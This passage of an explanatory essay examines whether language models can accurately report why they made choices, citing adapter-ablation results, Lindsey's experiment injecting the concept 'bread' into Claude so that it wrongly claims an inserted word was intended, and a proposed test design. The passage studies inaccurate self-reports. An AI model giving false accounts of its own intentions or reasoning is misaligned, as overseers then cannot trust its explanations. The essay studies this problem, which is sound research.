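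As a further check, the researchers left on only the parts that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is the most direct evidence here that an accurate report can draw on the same preferences that produce the choices. It also partly answers the objection that Plunkett's models might have retrieved stored facts. If a stored fact about Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings also drives the choices made for him, a model that retrieves it is reporting a real cause. But the result doesn't show that the model observes itself making any particular choice. A model that silently repeated the choice to report on it would also use the same parts of the model.

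The measure can't yet identify an individual model as trustworthy, because the two groups' scores overlap. All the models that reported accurately were also built on the version with more training, which could explain some of the difference. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within one model, similarity correlated only .20 with report accuracy, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

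### From noticing a concept to knowing a reason

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it did something. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended.

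Claude was therefore using its earlier activations as well as the text. But it was wrong to think it had chosen the word. Wegner and Wheatley's participants made a similar mistake when they thought they had chosen a stop that was forced. In both cases, a misleading cue produced a false belief about an intention, as Carruthers' theory would predict.

Noticing a concept is also different from knowing what effect it had, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students could remember the word pairs without knowing whether the pairs had influenced them. An anomaly detector would be little help with the addition problem, because nothing unusual happened when Claude added 36 and 59. Most of the explanations people want from a model are about ordinary processing like this.

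An experimenter could test whether a model knows why it made a choice by injecting the concept of noise while the model chooses between flats. Running each choice again without the injection would show whether the injection had changed it. The experimenter would stop the injection before asking the model for its reason, and would ask a second model, given the same text, to explain the same choice. Because the injection might make the first model mention noise even when it had not changed the choice, the experimenter would need to compare equally strong injections that did and did not change the choice. If the first model cited noise mainly when the injection had changed its choice, and the second model could not do the same, the first would know something about why it chose.
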